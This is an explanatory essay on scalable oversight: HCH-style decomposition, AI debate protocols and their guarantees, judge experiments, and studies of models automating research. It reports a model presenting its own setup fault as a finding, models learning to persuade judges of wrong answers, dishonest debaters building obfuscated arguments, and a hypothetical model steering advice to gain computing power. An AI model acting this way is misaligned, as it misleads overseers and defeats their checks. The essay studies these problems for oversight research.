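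In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. The crowd workers had the same trouble when they chose a moral for a story and then couldn't work out which sentences to change. A sensible answer to "what should I try next?" can therefore leave the next worker without a definite task.

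One of the models, GPT-6 Astra, also failed to check its own approach. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its setup.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a round with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

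A model that relies on its first attempt stops at a choice that nobody examined, as in version (b) of the objection. The usual remedy in an HCH tree is to ask a helper, but the helper is a copy with the same preferences. If models favour their own work, a copy may approve the first idea for the same reasons the original produced it. Asking for a list of approaches before trying any might help more, since Labiad and colleagues found that longer lists of ideas led to solutions to additional problems.

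Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test. Agents had to discover a machine-learning technique that was new to them and improved a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the published improvement, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison is demanding because most ideas that human researchers try are not good enough to publish.

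These studies measured how well models handled whole tasks, so they can't show whether splitting the tasks would have helped. They do suggest that on open-ended research, a model's usual way of choosing an approach achieves only part of the gain that a good choice would bring. Deciding how to choose may therefore still matter a lot.

### Two proofs of famous conjectures

The record in mathematics looks very different. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four computer checks on the proof's 17 million lines, all of which finished without errors.

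It is fairly clear from Alpöge's account that he chose the approach. Mathematicians already had a proof of a related statement in which something like polynomials takes the place of whole numbers. That proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, Claude increasingly took the lead, and Alpöge wrote that it far outpaced him near the end. For example, Claude proposed how many times to repeat a construction that would replace multiplicity. Alpöge said he had little mastery of some of the mathematics this required.

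So a person chose the general direction, and the model chose many of the decisive steps. Alpöge's choice came from a prior he had learned over years, not from asking a helper who was new to the subject. As a student, he had planned to take on the problem decades later and had tried to get to know every tool he might recognise in it.

The approach also changed as the work went on. According to a timeline that Claude compiled for him, the first ideas date from 6 October, and two weeks later the pair switched for good to a particular sum over powers of primes. Each question in this long exchange could draw on everything before it, so the exchange resembles Harth's solitary thinker much more than a node with 15 minutes and one page of text. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can choose well over a long piece of work, at least after an expert has pointed it in the right direction,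 but it is almost no evidence about choosing in pieces.

Alpöge's role has no obvious counterpart in the second case. In early November, a research system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by its third day, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). The conjecture dates from 2008, so people had had 18 years to work on it.

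The system seems to deserve most of the credit for the approach, so this proof is harder than the first to reconcile with version (c). If finding an approach to a famous open problem always needed a person's insight, a three-day run shouldn't have been enough. But we can't tell from a finished proof how its finder organised the search. It could have come from one long line of thought, thousands of short attempts, or a tree of helpers who each saw a single lemma, and only the last would be a success for decomposed search.

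We can't infer a success rate from either proof, because companies announce the conjectures their systems prove and have less reason to announce failed runs. Mathematics also differs from most of Epoch AI's tasks in that a computer can check a completed proof of a lemma, so a system can try a strange approach and find out whether that part of it holds. GPT-6 Astra had no such check when it misread its own pilot experiment.

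## If the search is handed over, can an overseer still check it?

Ought's safety argument relied on people endorsing every step of a search, so it has a gap wherever the chain of questions ends in a trained model's guess or a random pick. People can't inspect that choice by splitting it into smaller ones, though they can still inspect every later step.

The natural reply is that an overseer only has to check the result, however the system found it. Christiano relied on this when he conceded that random search still leaves the problem of judging solutions securely unsolved. But some answers, such as a design for a transit system, are too large for one person to take in, so the reply works only if there is a way to check them.

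### Debate and the decomposition oracle

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to provide one. An AI system, usually called Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. In Harth's idealised version, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice gives an answer and a list of claims that support it. One of the claims is that the others really do imply the answer.
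2. Bob picks one claim to challenge.
3. Alice either supports that claim with a further list, in which case Bob picks again, or ends the debate.
4. When the debate ends, a human judge tries to verify the last claim. Alice wins if the judge succeeds, and Bob wins otherwise.

In ideal debate, all the claims that Bob could challenge form a tree much like an HCH tree, but a system powerful enough to search through every possible explanation chooses how to split them, rather than a person who doesn't know the answer yet. Harth therefore described debate as amplification plus a decomposition oracle, an imagined helper that always gives the best way to split a question. A node with this helper would never need to work out what to try next, so it would avoid both the regress and the alternating problem.

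Harth compared Alice to a professor choosing the clearest way to demonstrate a result, and an HCH node to a student trying to work it out. Suppose 10,000 explanations support an answer, and only one is simple enough for people to follow. A tree of checkable claims exists, but a node that can look at only 100 explanations, picked at random, has a 1% chance of finding it. So a tree of people might never find an argument even if people could check every step of it.

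### Checking one claim in a proof

Harth illustrated this with the exercise from chapter 9 of his textbook, which asks for a proof that no operator T on R⁷ makes T² + T + I nilpotent. R⁷ is the set of all lists of seven real numbers, and these lists are called vectors. An operator maps each vector to a vector in R⁷, preserving addition and scaling. T² means applying T twice, and I leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into a list of zeros.

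His proof consists of seven claims:

1. There is a vector v, not all zeros, that T simply multiplies by some number λ.
2. T² + T + I therefore multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. If we call this number α, then α is greater than 0.
5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that T² + T + I multiplies v by a positive number.
6. Applying T² + T + I to v any number of times, k, therefore gives αᵏv, which is never all zeros.
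7. So T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

The smallest possible α is ¾. Ten applications would then shrink v to about 6% of its original size, but no number of applications would reduce it to zero.

If Bob challenges claim 3, the judge only has to multiply out the right-hand side, which gives λ² + λ + ¼ + ¾. This takes school algebra, and the judge doesn't need to know what "nilpotent" means. For claim 1, the judge can look up a theorem that guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the number of dimensions is odd. Harth thought only claims 2 and 7 required explaining the field's concepts.

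Finding the proof is harder than checking it, because a student has to think of following a single vector and then of rewriting λ² + λ + 1 as a square plus a positive number. The student could also spend an hour wondering what is special about seven dimensions, when any odd number would do. A judge who checks claim 3 never has to consider that question.

Verifying claim 3 supports the whole proof only if Bob would have challenged any false claim. When Bob can always find the mistake, the judge has little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) considered a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the computation has a million steps, each combining two yes-or-no values, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. But this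 result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

Alex Zhu, a writer on LessWrong, raised a related doubt about HCH. Christiano hoped that an HCH tree with a somewhat larger budget than another system could learn everything that system knew. Zhu asked why this should hold for a system that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for solving problems through sudden insights he couldn't explain. Zhu thought step-by-step reasoning was enough to verify Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians had confirmed, but saw no reason why it should reproduce the intuitions behind them.

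Wei Dai thought that HCH would have to work out how such a system reasoned and then reason the same way. This seemed possible to him, but he thought it would perhaps take a great deal of computation. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need at most a fixed multiple of the computation available to the system. With a multiple of ten, HCH would need at most 1,000 steps for a system that takes 100. Dai suspected that the number of steps could grow much faster. If it doubled with each step the system took, HCH would need about 10³⁰ steps for the same system. Another commenter suggested that an overseer could instead treat any computation it can't understand within its own computing limit as a problem. This would be safer, but the overseer might also reject the intuitions that make the system useful.

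One reader objected that the stories about Ramanujan are exaggerated. In one, he hears a puzzle about finding a house on a street where the house numbers on either side of it add up to the same total. On a street of eight houses, the answer is house 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 8. Ramanujan immediately knows that the general solution is a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested inside it. The reader thought an experienced mathematician could reduce the puzzle to a well-known equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once.

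Ramanujan also remarked from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). But Berndt, a mathematician who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had written this down before he came to England.

The objection helps explain Ramanujan's speed, but it doesn't help HCH much. On the reader's account, he was fast because he had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on one kind of problem. A node with 15 minutes can't acquire the prior he learned from that work.

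Checking can be difficult for the same reason. Barnes and Christiano argued in *Debate update* that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. The experts' confidence may rest on concepts and experience that a step-by-step argument would have to leave out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument a person could check may be too long even for the AI to write out.

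### Mistakes that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that quick tests show is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't say which without learning something about the factors. If he picks one at random, Alice can split that range in two, and he faces the same problem again. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a judge, but they could construct arguments of this kind that were harder to recognise, and could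 do so for every physics question they had been studying.

Debate spares the judge from having to find a good split, but it requires Bob to find the bad claim, and choosing which claim to challenge is itself an open-ended search. If one claim in 1,000 is false and Bob has no idea which, he has a 0.1% chance of picking it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many mistakes.

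### Debating without knowing where the mistake is

Newer protocols let Bob win without finding the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in which Alice splits her answer into claims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The further Bob's estimate was off in the direction Alice named, the larger her reward.

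Suppose Alice makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she earns very little.

The same strategy can defeat an honest Alice. If all 100 claims are true and the answer needs every one of them, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. By treating the claims as independent, he can then say that the argument has only a 37% chance of being right, although he is off by only one percentage point on each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win, but only when her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims can't greatly change the probability of the answer. Long proofs generally aren't stable, and the researchers suggested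 leaving those to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A July 2026 correction fixed a mistake in the original definition of stability. The corrected guarantee still has two weaknesses. It holds on average across questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a claim, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't, without knowing anything about the papers beforehand. If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all. Under the protocol, Alice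 loses if her argument is this sensitive.

If the papers' own claims need similar support, the debate can continue through more layers. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of three layers, he catches a false answer one time in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises his chance of catching it to 95%, whereas the full tree has about 970,000 (99³) claims at the bottom. On every question, each side does best by being honest, whatever the other side does.

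Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. When every claim has to hold, picking claims at random doesn't reduce the number that people must check. Somebody can check all seven claims about T, so this isn't a problem there, but it matters for a design with 10,000 parts that fails if one of them is wrong.

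Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed that stable reasoning may not need a second debater. Suppose an answer can be wrong only if more than 1% of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If the answer is wrong, checking 300 of those judgements at random would reveal a mistake about 95% of the time. Their protocol also has to confirm that the AI asked the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. They suggested making more tasks stable by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

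These are substantial improvements, but they don't provide a decomposition oracle. Alice still has to find a stable argument, and she may not be able to, even for a true answer she is sure of.

### How well do judges do in practice?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the experiment didn't test whether debate exposes bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

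A critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge uses its objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

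People may benefit from debate more than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and found that reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed. The improvement for people is encouraging because about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. But each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and far below the reliability that the theorems assume. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide.

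### What a correct answer leaves out

Even a perfect judge of answers would miss some of what Ought wanted to inspect. A valid proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that it was the most useful theorem to prove. Likewise, a sound research plan may not be the best one available.

This matters most if the system that chose the approach has aims of its own. *Unexploitable search* considers tasks such as coding and research advice, which have many correct solutions. Suppose 20 experiments are all worth running, and a model always recommends the one that gives it the most computing power. Every recommendation passes the check, but over time the model gains the computing power it was aiming for. The post proposes a game between AI systems that would remove the advantage of choosing this way. *How to safely use an optimizer* raises the same concern about a powerful but untrusted search system.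 Its answer may score very well, but the user can't tell whether it is the best one or was chosen for another purpose. Debate can have this problem too. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters can be honest and follow the rules and still disclose information they shouldn't.

An overseer could ask Alice to defend the claim that her approach is the best. With 20 known approaches, she has to be right about all 19 comparisons, so checking them at random wouldn't save the judge any work. A judge could still go through all 19, but this isn't possible in an open-ended search, where nobody has the full list of approaches.

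Bob can help by naming a better approach than Alice's, since the judge then has only two to compare. But he has to find it first, and if he is a copy of Alice, he will tend to overlook the same approaches she does.
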